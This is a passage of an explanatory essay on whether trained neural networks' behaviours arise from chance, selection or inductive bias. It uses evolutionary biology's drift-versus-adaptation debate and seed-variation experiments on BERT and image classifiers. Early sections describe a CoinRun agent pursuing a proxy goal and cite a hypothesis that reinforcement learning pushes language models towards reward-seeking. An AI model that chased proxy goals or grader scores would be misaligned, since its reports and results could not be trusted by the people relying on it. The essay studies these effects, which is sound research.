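# Chance as the default explanation of trained behaviour: what differences between training runs show

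## What does it mean to explain a trained behaviour by chance?

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that determine how strongly each processing unit acts on the next. An automatic procedure called training finds these weights, using random numbers at many points. Two networks trained on the same data with the same method can therefore end up with different weights, and they may also behave differently.

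When a trained network does something its developers did not intend, researchers often look for the cause in what training rewarded. The behaviour may instead be an accident of that training run, which a second run would not have repeated. Telling these explanations apart requires some idea of which parts of training are random.

### How training works

As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, a network passes its input through layers of connected units, or neurons, and training adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. Training starts from random weights. The program takes a small batch of examples, runs them through the network and computes the loss, a number that is large when the network's answers are far from the right ones. For every weight it works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and it moves the weight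 a little in the direction that lowers it. One step is then

new weights = old weights − η × g

where g, the gradient, lists how sensitive the loss is to each weight, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The program repeats this with the next batch, usually for many thousands of steps. Each batch is only a sample of the data, so g is only an estimate of the correction that the whole dataset would call for. A different batch would push the weights in a slightly different direction.

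In reinforcement learning, the network tries something and receives a reward, with no right answer to compare against. Training then makes the attempts that earned more than average more probable. Developers use this method for game-playing agents (programs that choose actions) and, after a first stage of learning from text, for language models. The network's own attempts are its training data, so what it learns depends partly on which actions it happens to try.

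### What the seed fixes

A computer normally gets its "random" numbers from a formula that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long series that looks random. The same seed gives the same series. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the parts of training that commonly depend on these numbers: the starting weights, the order of the training data, random changes to the examples (such as flipping an image) and techniques such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. In reinforcement learning, the choice of which actions to try often depends on them too.

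Training runs with the same seed can still differ. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and rounding makes the total depend slightly on the order. In one check by Summers and Dinneen, a single low-level operation varied by 0.003%. Developers cannot control this variation with a seed, but they can switch it off, which reduces speed by about 15%. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), a documentation page for a widely used training library, warns that identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across software versions or types of processor.

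A recipe is everything developers choose about training: the data, architecture (the layout of the network), objective and settings. A training run is one execution of the recipe from start to finish, and it produces one model. Replicate runs share a recipe and differ only in the random seed or in uncontrolled hardware noise.

### Why one recipe can give different models

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and answers a question by computing a·x + b·y. In every training example, x and y both equal 1 and the right answer is 10, so any pair of weights that adds up to 10 has zero loss. Since x and y are always equal, each correction changes both weights by the same amount. A run that starts from a = 0 and b = 0 therefore ends at a = 5 and b = 5, while a run that starts from a = 8 and b = 0 ends at a = 9 and b = 1. On a new input with x = 1 and y = 0, the first model answers 5 and the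 second answers 9, and the training data don't determine which is right.

Machine-learning researchers call this condition underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines it for a whole pipeline, the procedure that trains a model and then checks it on held-out data (examples of the same kind as the training data, kept back for testing). A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many models with similarly good held-out performance. This causes trouble when those models behave differently elsewhere, though the definition does not require that they do. Held-out performance does not distinguish between them, so the pipeline may not return a good model even if one exists. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes the same problem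 as a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those the pipeline enforces.

Two training runs can produce models that have different weights but compute the same thing. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not what the network computes. An explanation by chance depends on whether the models behave differently on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs of a kind that training did not contain.

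D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, where the training data make the wrong solution score best. Their example is a classifier of skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors draw around lesions they judge cancerous. The ink helps predict the diagnosis in such images, so any run that learns the data well should learn to use it, and training the model again would not fix the problem.

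### A coin at the right-hand end

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a version in which the coin always lies at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The coin earns a reward of 10, nothing else earns anything, and the level ends when the agent reaches the coin. (What their agents did on other levels comes later, with the rest of the experiments on goals.)

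An agent does well on these levels whether it has learned to get the coin or to go right. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, uses R for the reward for getting the coin and R′ for a reward for reaching the right-hand end. The two rewards are equal on every training level and differ only when somebody moves the coin. "Go right" is therefore a proxy goal, which is a goal that matches the intended one in training and differs from it elsewhere.

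The word "goal" here describes behaviour, without implying anything about what the agent wants. Langosco and colleagues use the term "behavioral objective" for the reward that an agent appears to optimise. This objective can be ambiguous, since an agent that heads right might be optimising for moving right or for reaching the tall wall at the end of the level.

Suppose a trained agent runs straight past a coin in the middle of a level and stops at the right-hand end. Why did it end up with the goal of reaching that end?

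**Training may have rewarded it more.** Even if R and R′ give the same reward at the end of every training level, an agent pursuing one goal may reach the end more often than an agent pursuing the other. An agent that steers by the coin has to find it on the screen, and may mistake something else for the coin and die on the way. If attempts to go right succeed more often, they collect more reward on average, and training strengthens whatever produced them. This is directional selection, in which the training signal favours one behaviour over the alternatives because it scores better.

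An adaptive story explains a behaviour by saying that training rewarded it. Such stories are common in work on language models. For example, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) hypothesises that reinforcement learning pushes models towards reward-seeking because keeping track of what the grader scores highly is a reliable way to earn reward under almost any reward function.

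Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give "selection" a mathematical form, which turns out to be the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s score how far an attempt shows some trait, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies the probability of that attempt. For a trait that an observer can read off the attempt itself, the average level of the trait changes by

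ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

the covariance of the two. If half of an agent's attempts go right, and one step multiplies the probability of those attempts by 1.1 and of all others by 0.9, the covariance is 0.05 and the share rises from 50% to 55%.

In the equation, a trait can rise because it tends to occur in the same attempts as something that earns reward, which Soubki and colleagues call hitchhiking. If the agent's successful attempts also happen to contain a lot of needless jumping, the jumping will spread even though no reward depends on it. ω also measures what happened to the probabilities in one run, including the effects of luck. A positive covariance therefore shows that probability moved towards going right in that run, but not that going right scores better or that probability would move the same way with other random numbers.

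**Going right may have been easier to learn.** Perhaps a fully trained coin-seeker would score just as well, but training seldom produces one. This would be an example of inductive bias, a learner's tendency to reach some solutions more readily than others that fit the training data equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn when they rely on simpler features, or on features that suit the network better. That is plausible here, because an agent can go right without learning to recognise a coin. Directional selection would not explain the absence of coin-seekers in this case, because they would have earned just as much reward in training.

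**This run may simply have fallen that way.** Contingency is dependence on the accidents of a particular run, so that a rerun could have ended otherwise. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* shows how small accidents can grow when two options earn the same reward. Apply the idea to the coin, with an agent that goes right in 10% of its attempts, seeks the coin in 10% and fails in the remaining 80%. Success by either route earns 1 and failure earns 0. The agent keeps a preference score for each option, from which the program computes the probabilities, and training changes each score in proportion to

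(number of times tried) × (reward − average reward in the batch)

Suppose a batch of eight attempts happens to contain two that go right, six failures and no coin-seeking. The average reward is 0.25. Going right gets a push of 2 × 0.75 = 1.5, failing gets 6 × (−0.25) = −1.5, and coin-seeking gets nothing, because the agent never tried it. With a step size of one half, and probabilities proportional to the exponential of the scores, going right climbs from 10% to about 31%. Coin-seeking rises only to about 15%, and only because failure has become less likely. The next batch will probably contain more attempts to go right, which will reinforce that behaviour further. If the two lucky attempts had gone for the coin instead, the same arithmetic would have favoured coin-seeking. Random starting weights can also give one behaviour a head start, without any luck in the sampling. Geodesic offers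 these models as aids to intuition and says explicitly that they do not prove that large language models behave this way.

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process and its dynamics. Those details include deliberate changes to the training recipe as well as accidents. Contingency is the form of path dependence that comes only from the accidents.

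### What a second run would show

The three explanations make different predictions about what happens when somebody trains the agent again.

| Why the agent goes right | Same recipe, many new seeds | Training score of a coin-seeker | What should change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional selection | Nearly every run goes right | Lower | Removing the advantage in reward |
| Inductive bias | Nearly every run goes right | The same | A different network, or a coin that is easier to see |
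| Contingency | Some runs go right, others seek the coin | The same | A new seed |

Repeating the run with new seeds can separate contingency from selection and inductive bias, but it can't separate those two from each other, because both predict that runs will agree. To do that, researchers have to compare training scores or change the recipe. Underspecification therefore does not guarantee contingency. The coin recipe does not specify the goal, but a strong inductive bias could still lead to the same goal in every run.

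A single trained agent is weak evidence for any of these explanations over the others, because it has the same weights, earns the same score and runs past the same coin whichever is true. Suppose selection or inductive bias would make an agent almost certain to go right, while contingency would give it a 50% chance. One agent that goes right is then at most twice as probable under selection or inductive bias as under contingency. Studying its weights closely might show what this agent responds to, but not what other training runs would have produced.

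The explanations can also be true together. If nine runs in ten go right, selection or inductive bias may explain why most do, while the seed explains why a given run was one of the nine. "Chance" here can include unequal odds.

Second training runs are rare for the largest models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so anyone trying to explain such a system's behaviour will usually have only one model of its kind to study.

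### Chance as a null hypothesis

In statistics, the null hypothesis is usually the claim that there is no effect, and researchers reject it only when their data would be very improbable if it were true. More loosely, it is the explanation people accept until the evidence favours another. Some evolutionary biologists treat drift, which is change in a population due to chance in who reproduces, as the null hypothesis, and want it ruled out before anyone calls a trait an adaptation. Contingency could play the same role for neural networks. Must it be ruled out before anyone explains a learned goal by saying that training selected for it?

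Whether a trained behaviour arose by chance affects what developers should expect and do. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that very similar behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes once a model is in use, depending on the motivation behind it. If selection produced a bad motivation, the next model from the same recipe will probably share it, and developers should change what they reward. If the bad motivation arose by chance in one run, training again with a new seed might remove it, but a good motivation that arose by chance could disappear just as easily. A developer who has ruled out chance still has to decide between selection and inductive bias, because either could produce the same result in every run.

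## Why do some evolutionary biologists make drift the default, and why do others object?

Biologists have argued about the role of chance in evolution since at least the 1930s. They disagree about the facts, such as how many of the differences between species exist because they helped organisms survive and reproduce. They also disagree about method, specifically whether a researcher should start by assuming chance or selection when there is little evidence about a trait.

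### Genetic drift in a population of ten

Imagine ten bacteria in a drop of water, five red and five blue. Colour has no effect on survival or reproduction. The drop can feed only ten bacteria, so every generation has ten members, each descended from a parent drawn at random from the generation before. Some parents leave several offspring and others leave none. On average the new generation will have five reds, but it will have exactly five only about a quarter of the time, just as ten coin tosses usually don't give exactly five heads.

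Suppose seven of the new generation are red. The next draw starts from seven, so nothing pulls the number back towards five. The share of reds keeps changing at random until it reaches 0% or 100%, typically after a dozen or so generations, and then stays there unless a mutation brings the lost colour back. This random change is called genetic drift, and a variant reaches fixation when every member of the population carries it. Red has no advantage over blue, and if the same ten bacteria started again, blue would reach fixation half the time. A biologist who arrived after red had reached fixation might still look for an advantage to explain it.

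A new mutation starts with a single carrier. If it has no effect on fitness, each of the N individuals in the population is equally likely to become the ancestor of all later generations, so the mutation's probability of reaching fixation is 1/N. That is 10% for the ten bacteria in the drop of water and one in a million for a population of a million. Drift is also slower in large populations. The share of reds typically shifts by about 16 percentage points per generation among ten bacteria, but by only 0.05 points among a million.

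### The point at which selection takes over

Now suppose the mutation does affect fitness. The selection coefficient, s, measures by how much. With s = 0.01, carriers leave on average 1% more offspring than the others, and with s = −0.01 they leave 1% fewer. For organisms with a single set of chromosomes, a standard approximation gives the probability that one new mutation will reach fixation:

P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

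| Population size | 1% advantage | No effect | 1% disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.9% | 10% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.0% | 0.01% | practically zero |

A 1% advantage hardly changes a mutation's chance of fixation among ten bacteria, but among 10,000 it makes fixation about 200 times as likely as it is for a mutation with no effect. This difference comes from the product Ns in the denominator. When Ns is close to zero, the numerator is roughly 2s and the denominator is roughly 2Ns, so P is roughly 1/N, as it would be under pure chance. When Ns is large and positive, the denominator is close to 1, so P is roughly 2s regardless of population size.

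Koonin (2016), in *Splendor and misery of adaptation*, states the resulting rule that selection determines what happens to a mutation if |Ns| is far above 1, and drift does if |Ns| is below 1. Chance still matters above the threshold. A new mutation with a 1% advantage in a population of 10,000 disappears 98% of the time, usually while it has only a few carriers. Selection becomes reliable once the mutation is common, or if the same mutation keeps arising.

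N in this rule is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population (like the one in the drop) that would drift as much as the real one. It is often much smaller than the actual number of individuals, because population crashes and unequal reproduction increase drift. Koonin puts it at around 10^9 for bacteria and their relatives and 10^4 to 10^5 for animals.

A mutation that reduces fitness by one part in a million has s = −10^−6. In bacteria, |Ns| is then 1,000, and selection will remove the mutation. In animals, |Ns| is between 0.01 and 0.1, and the mutation will spread or disappear almost as if it were harmless. Koonin uses this contrast to explain why bacteria have compact genomes made up mostly of protein-coding genes, while such genes make up only about 1.5% of the DNA of mammals. Even a few useless letters of DNA reduce a bacterium's fitness enough for selection to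 remove them. Some parasitic bacteria do carry broken genes, probably, according to Koonin, because their populations have repeatedly shrunk to small numbers.

### The case for a neutral default

In the 1950s and 1960s, most biologists credited selection with almost all evolutionary change. The geneticist Motoo Kimura challenged this view in 1968 with what became the neutral theory of molecular evolution, which attributes most differences between species in their proteins and DNA to drift. He first argued from a limit on the speed of selection. For selection to replace one gene variant with another, carriers of the old variant have to die early or leave fewer offspring, and a population can sustain only so much of this loss at a time. Kimura extrapolated from a few proteins to the whole genome and found far more replacements than the limit allowed. The limit doesn't apply to neutral replacements,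 so he concluded that most replacements must be neutral.

That argument no longer holds. Kern and Hahn, in *The Neutral Theory in Light of Natural Selection*, point out that Kimura overestimated the number of protein-coding sites in the genome about a hundredfold, and that correcting this alone removes the conflict. They add that later theoretical work suggested that the limit is much looser.

Kimura also had an argument from the pace of evolution. If each of N individuals has a probability μ of a neutral mutation, then Nμ mutations arise per generation, and each has a probability of 1/N of reaching fixation. The rate at which neutral differences accumulate is therefore

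Nμ × 1/N = μ

Population size cancels out, so proteins should change at a steady rate as long as the mutation rate is steady. The few proteins for which Kimura had data seemed to do so. Later data showed that the rate varies more than predicted, but the derivation still gives researchers a definite number to compare with observations. According to Quanta Magazine's *Theorists Debate How 'Neutral' Evolution Really Is* (2018), the neutral model became a popular default partly because it is simple. It needs one main input, the product of population size and mutation rate, and researchers can ignore quantities that are hard to estimate, such as the strength of selection. This is a practical reason to start with the neutral model, but it doesn't make the model more likely to be true.

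Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, complained instead about standards of evidence. They accused their colleagues of accepting an adaptive story as soon as it sounded plausible, and of replacing it with another if it failed. In one of their examples, Barash placed a stuffed male bluebird near two nests while the resident male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the model less each time, and their aggression towards their own mates fell almost to zero. Barash argued that a male has more to lose from a rival before his mate has laid her eggs. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the males had learned that the model was a fake. Barash could have separated the two explanations by showing the model to a male for the first time after the eggs were laid, but he did not.

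Another group repeated the study with a closely related species and found no such aggression towards females. They kept the original explanation and proposed that replacement mates might be scarcer in their species, so that it would be too risky for males to drive a partner away. Both results then counted as consistent with evolutionary theory.

The rival explanation in this example is learning, not drift. Gould and Lewontin list drift as one of several neglected alternatives, which also include features that are by-products of something else. Their title refers to one such by-product, the tapering spaces between the arches under a dome. These spaces result from the geometry of the arches, however well the mosaics suit them. Gould and Lewontin wanted biologists to consider and test several kinds of explanation, which does not require making chance the default.

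The geneticist Michael Lynch went further in a 2007 article on the origins of complex organisms. He wrote that "nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of population genetics", meaning that anyone offering an adaptive explanation has to show that selection was strong enough to produce the trait. His account of genome structure assumes that extra DNA is slightly harmful, because it gives mutations more places to do damage. Small populations accumulate it anyway, because selection is too weak to remove it. In *Statistical Inference on the Mechanisms of Genome Evolution* (2011), Lynch objects to calling these models neutral, because they assume that the extra DNA is harmful. He calls them non-adaptive and argues that adaptive explanations of genome structure need to be compared with a baseline of this kind.

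Koonin's main example is introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt genes. The cell copies them along with the rest of the gene and then cuts them out of the copy. Most introns contain no detectable genes and differ freely between closely related species, which suggests that selection is not preserving them. Some do contain useful sequences, so an adaptive explanation for introns is easy to find.

A rough calculation supports Koonin's argument. Each intron adds about 25 letters of DNA that must stay intact for the cell to cut it out correctly. At roughly the human mutation rate, one mutation per letter every 100 million generations, an intron lowers its carrier's fitness by about 2.5 × 10^−7. With N between 10^4 and 10^5, |Ns| is between 0.0025 and 0.025, far below the threshold. So introns could have spread through early genomes as mobile pieces of DNA and then remained because selection was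 too weak to remove them.

This account still allows for much adaptation. Koonin argues that because selection could not remove introns from genes one by one, it favoured general remedies, including machinery that cuts introns precisely out of the RNA copies of genes and a system that destroys faulty copies. He asks biologists to assume neutrality first, then look for evidence of selection that could overturn that assumption.

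Koonin also reports a failed prediction. If strong selection removes everything dispensable, the bacteria under the strongest selection should have the fewest genes, but they tend to have more. He attributes this to genes acquired from other bacteria, which he says are useful on average. He concludes that the assumptions about those genes were wrong and that the core theory is sound. This resembles the habit Gould and Lewontin criticised of replacing a failed explanation with another of the same type. But Koonin has stronger support than Barash offered for his explanation of the bluebirds, because researchers compared Koonin's mathematical model with real genome sizes.

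### Objections to starting with chance

Mayr (1983), in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?*, argues that researchers should instead try selection first, and call a trait a product of chance, tentatively, only when every attempt to explain it by selection has failed. Almost any evolutionary change might have happened by chance, he writes, but nobody can ever prove that it did, whereas a biologist can make selection probable by showing that it would favour the trait.

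Mayr saw nothing wrong with trying a second adaptive hypothesis after the first one fails, because other sciences do the same. Researchers who studied how birds find their way tested the sun, the stars, magnetism and smell in turn. He also argued that asking "what is this for?" has led to many discoveries. William Harvey discovered the circulation of the blood partly by asking why veins have valves. A researcher who had attributed the valves to chance would have had no reason to investigate further.

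Mayr accepted that chance matters. Avalanches and floods kill fit and unfit animals alike, and where several routes lead to the same useful trait, chance often decides which one a species takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* distinguishes three views. Empirical adaptationism holds that selection by itself is enough to explain most traits. Explanatory adaptationism holds that explaining adaptations is the main task of evolutionary biology. Methodological adaptationism holds that looking for adaptation first is the most efficient way to study a trait, which could be true even if adaptations were rare. The encyclopedia lists Mayr as a supporter of the explanatory and methodological views who rejected the empirical one.

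Mayr's rule has two weaknesses. It has no clear stopping point, because an inventive biologist can always think of another possible advantage. And showing that selection would favour a trait today does not show that selection produced it, since a trait may become useful long after it arose. His best example avoids the second problem. Unrelated groups of fleas that live on the same kinds of host have independently evolved similar bristles, which match the host's hair so closely that a specialist can look at an unfamiliar flea and describe its host. Chance would be very unlikely to produce the same match repeatedly.

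Whether Mayr is right that nobody can prove chance also depends on the kind of trait. He was writing mainly about organs, behaviour and other visible features, for which nobody can calculate what drift alone would have produced. For DNA sequences, researchers can often estimate N, s and the mutation rate well enough to say whether selection could have had much effect. According to the encyclopedia, many biologists who think selection explains most visible traits accept that it has much less influence on DNA and protein sequences.

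The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd argued in 2015 that the problem starts with the question biologists ask. If they ask what a trait is for, only a function counts as an answer, and evidence that the trait has no function looks like a failure to find one. She wants them to ask instead which evolutionary factors account for the trait's form and distribution. Selection, drift, ancestry and by-products of development are then all possible answers, and researchers can test each without treating any as a last resort. Koonin also wants to replace "what is this for?" with a question about how the sequence evolved, but he gives that question a default answer.

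### Three meanings of "null"

William Bausman and Marta Halina object to the word "null". They wrote a chapter on the subject in Bausman's doctoral dissertation, *Neutral Theory, Biased World* (2016), before publishing an article on it in 2018. They argue that the experiment and the mathematics around it justify a statistical null hypothesis. If doctors decide by coin toss which patients receive a drug, the null hypothesis that the drug does nothing has exact consequences, because the doctors know how the coin behaves.

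Their main case lacks this kind of support. In 2001 the ecologist Stephen Hubbell published a neutral theory of communities such as the trees in a forest. It assumes that individuals of every species have the same chances of dying and reproducing. When a tree dies, a random local offspring or immigrant takes its place, so the numbers of each species drift. The rival theory is that species differ in ways that affect how they compete. Both theories propose causes for the pattern in the forest, but supporters of the neutral theory call theirs the null because its causes are simpler, and then favour it when the evidence is unclear. Bausman and Halina call this an unjustified rhetorical strategy, in which a preference for simplicity passes for good statistical practice. They find the same strategy in psychology, in debates about whether apes understand what others are thinking or only follow rules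 about how others behave.

"Null" can mean at least three things in these debates, and each needs different support.

A default can mean **a hypothesis for a statistical test**. The McDonald–Kreitman test, a standard way to look for selection on genes, compares mutations that change a protein with "silent" mutations that do not. Suppose that, within a species, researchers find 20 protein-changing variants for every 100 silent ones. If both kinds are neutral, the differences between this species and a related one should have the same ratio, so researchers who find 100 silent differences would expect 20 protein-changing ones. If they find 40, the extra 20 suggest that selection drove about half of the protein changes. The neutral hypothesis gives researchers a number to compare with the data, even if most changes are not neutral. But failing to reject it is weak evidence that the changes were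 neutral because, as Kern and Hahn note, the test cannot detect selection that acted on only one or a few differences, however strong the selection was.

It can also mean **a baseline**, a model of processes that are certainly at work and that every explanation has to include. All populations are finite, so they all drift, and an adaptive explanation should account for what drift does not explain. To defend a baseline, a researcher has to show that it contains the right processes in the right amounts. Bausman argues that Hubbell's supporters have not yet done this. A good fit between the neutral model and the data would support their conclusion that drift is the main cause only if they had independent reasons to think the model was the right baseline.

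Finally, it can mean **a claim about what is usually true**. If drift causes most differences of some kind, it is reasonable to guess that it caused the next one too. The claim needs evidence from many cases, and the guess may be poor for a different kind of trait.

Kimura's theory is a claim about what is usually true. Lynch mainly needs a baseline, and his includes harmful mutations as well as chance. Koonin describes his null as a hypothesis to test and reject, but leaving an intron untested doesn't show why it is there. To conclude that most introns are there by default, he needs evidence that selection on them is usually too weak, and his calculation with |Ns| provides some. Gould and Lewontin need only explanations that can fail a test, and Lloyd needs no default.

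Mayr's position also depends on a claim about what is usually true, although he does not present it that way. He wants biologists not to call a trait a product of chance until every adaptive explanation has failed, which makes sense only if selection usually produces traits of the kind he studied. He could recommend testing adaptive explanations first without assuming this. The philosopher Elliott Sober avoids defaults by comparing how probable the evidence would be under drift and under selection.

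### Does the neutral theory fit the data?

In an article for the neutral theory's fiftieth anniversary in 2018, Kern and Hahn concluded that the evidence has overwhelmingly rejected the theory. They treat it as a positive claim about nature, that differences between species come from neutral changes and that variation within species reflects a balance between mutation and drift. But they still use neutral models as null hypotheses in statistical tests. They admit to some discomfort about this, but point out that if selection were the null, failing to reject it would not be evidence for selection either.

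Kern and Hahn, who object to making drift the default, draw part of their evidence from the McDonald–Kreitman test. In fruit flies, the test suggests that selection drove about half of the changes in proteins. In humans, the overall estimate is zero, but Kern and Hahn point to strong signs of selection in proteins that interact with viruses and other pathogens.

They also rely on a pattern found in many plants and animals. Parents shuffle their chromosomes when they make eggs and sperm, and regions of the genome that are shuffled less often tend to have less genetic variation. Selection can explain this, because when it favours or removes a mutation, the neighbouring DNA spreads or disappears with it unless shuffling separates them. Kern and Hahn conclude that selection affects almost every part of every genome, including mutations that don't themselves affect fitness.

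Jensen, Payseur and colleagues (2019), in *The importance of the Neutral Theory in 1968 and 50 years on*, replied that this attacks too narrow a version of the theory. The estimates for fruit flies concern DNA that codes for proteins, which makes up less than 2% of the human genome. Low variation in regions with little shuffling may largely reflect the removal of harmful mutations, which supporters of the neutral theory have long accepted. In an analysis of human data, a model based on this removal fitted much better than one in which beneficial mutations spread repeatedly. Jensen and colleagues also pointed out that selection on neighbouring DNA reduces a region's effective population size, which makes drift more important there, but does not change a neutral mutation's probability of fixation.

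They propose a baseline for studying genomes that combines drift, the removal of harmful mutations and the history of the population. History matters because changes in a population's size and movements can leave patterns in DNA that look like the effects of selection. Researchers who add beneficial mutations to this baseline have to show that they are needed to explain the data. The authors expect adaptive storytelling to spread without such a baseline. Kern and Hahn also want models that combine selection with population history, but they warn against "non-adaptive storytelling", in which a flexible enough account of a population's past can hide real selection.

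Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions. In *Moderating the neutralist–selectionist debate*, de Jong, van Oosterhout and colleagues distinguish the neutral theory from strict neutrality, the hypothesis that mutations have no effect on fitness. Many tests presented as refuting the neutral theory refute only strict neutrality, which the neutral theory's supporters do not believe. Both sides accept that harmful mutations are common and that selection removes them. They disagree about how often beneficial mutations spread, and a test that rejects strict neutrality may provide no evidence about that.

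*Half a Century of Controversy* (Galtier, 2024) finds mixed evidence for drift in proteins. Estimates of the share of protein changes due to beneficial mutations range from almost zero to about 90%, depending partly on the species, the genes and the method. Galtier considers the early claim that most protein changes are neutral clearly rejected. But species with small populations also accumulate more slightly harmful protein changes, as expected if drift can overcome weak selection. There is less support for Lynch's view of genome size, because population size predicts it poorly in bacteria and the results for animals and plants are inconsistent.

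Galtier also describes a case in which neither pure drift nor adaptation was the right explanation. DNA is written in four letters, A, C, G and T, and some long stretches of mammal and bird genomes are unusually rich in G and C. Some biologists explained these stretches as an adaptation to warm blood. Data on variation within species then showed that G and C variants were more common than the alternatives, which looked like selection and did not fit a simple neutral model. The cause turned out to be a bias in how cells pass on DNA. When chromosomes exchange material, an individual that has inherited different letters from its two parents passes on G or C more often than A or T. These letters can therefore spread without helping the organism.

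## How differently do networks generalize when only the seed changes?

Researchers can retrain a small neural network with a new seed to see whether a behaviour appears again, which biologists can seldom do with evolution. They have repeated training from a handful of times to 60,000 times. The runs usually score almost the same on held-out data, but on out-of-distribution inputs some behaviours hardly vary between runs and others vary enormously.

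### One hundred copies of BERT

An early and influential experiment used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT first learns to fill in missing words in Wikipedia articles and books, a stage called pretraining. It then learns one task from labelled examples in a much shorter stage called fine-tuning. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned a single pretrained BERT 100 times on the same data. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of the classifier, a small layer on top of BERT that turns its output into an answer.

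The task was to read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. On 9,815 held-out sentence pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They also tended to make the same mistakes. On average, two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the pairs, and there were 526 pairs that all 100 models got wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, which contains sentence pairs that a model relying on shortcuts can get wrong. In the training data, the second sentence often follows from the first when the two share most of their words, so a model can score well by checking for shared words without working out who did what to whom. This shortcut gives the right answer in half of HANS and the wrong one in the other half. The table shows some results from the half where it fails, in which the second sentence never follows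 from the first. Guessing would score 50%.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | 14% | 41% | 70% |
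| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The first row shows the simplest case, in which the subject and object swap places. At least one model got every such pair wrong, and another got two-thirds of them right, although their scores on the ordinary test were nearly the same.

The models scored fairly similarly to one another on five of the six broad categories in HANS. In the three where the shortcut works, every model scored at least 93%. In two of the three where it fails, nearly all the models did badly, with scores of 1% to 14% and 3% to 24%. Only the category that contains the swaps had a wide range, from 5% to 55%. These averages hide some variation within categories, since the "unless" sentences in the third row belong to one of the steadier ones.

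All 100 models failed on the passive sentences in the last row of the table, so the cause must be something the runs had in common, such as the training examples or the network's inductive bias, rather than chance differences in fine-tuning. How well a model handled swaps, however, depended on its seed. A researcher who had trained only the best model might have concluded that this training data teaches BERT to tell subjects from objects, even though the worst model learned from the same data.

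The runs also started from the same pretrained weights, so the failure on passives could be an accident of the single pretraining run that produced them. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the models would have varied even more if pretraining had also varied between runs. They attributed the variation to the many sets of weights that fit the training data equally well, which a later section discusses.

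### Stress tests in other fields

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues tested whether underspecification matters in practice by looking for the same pattern in several other uses of machine learning. They trained a model several times, usually changing only the seed, and confirmed that the models had similar held-out scores. They then compared the models on stress tests, which are sets of inputs chosen to check one requirement. A stress test may use a new kind of input, compare groups within the data, or change one detail of an input to see whether the answer changes.

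They required more than a wide spread of scores on a stress test. They also checked whether the ordinary score predicted the stress-test score, which would mean that some models were simply better than others, and whether the models differed systematically or had only made scattered errors.

The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photographs. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation (roughly, the distance between a typical run and the average) of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of these photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. On brightened versions, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A model's score on the ordinary photographs did not predict its score on the altered ones.

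They also fine-tuned a larger and more accurate classifier 30 times. Its scores varied less than those of ResNet-50 on pixelated photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, but more on low-contrast photographs, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points compared with 0.8 for ResNet-50.

The evidence from medical imaging is thinner. Researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease using images from four types of camera, then tested them on a fifth. The models' scores varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test, by an amount that chance in the choice of images would rarely produce (p = 0.007). The researchers also compared calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Two of the models had almost identical calibration on the familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

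Ten models that classify skin conditions gave a weaker result. Their accuracy differed more on some skin types than overall, but scores from small groups of patients are noisier anyway. The researchers checked four skin types for this, and only one showed more variation than noise would easily explain (p = 0.03). One such result in four checks is not much evidence, and the researchers call it exploratory.

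**Gender and occupation.** D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a large version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each of the five 20 times, for a total of 100 models per task. In one task, the model rates how similar two sentences are. The stress test checks whether a model rates "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeats this for many professions. The researchers then calculated the correlation between these ratings and the real percentage of women in each profession, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the ratings follow the percentages perfectly.

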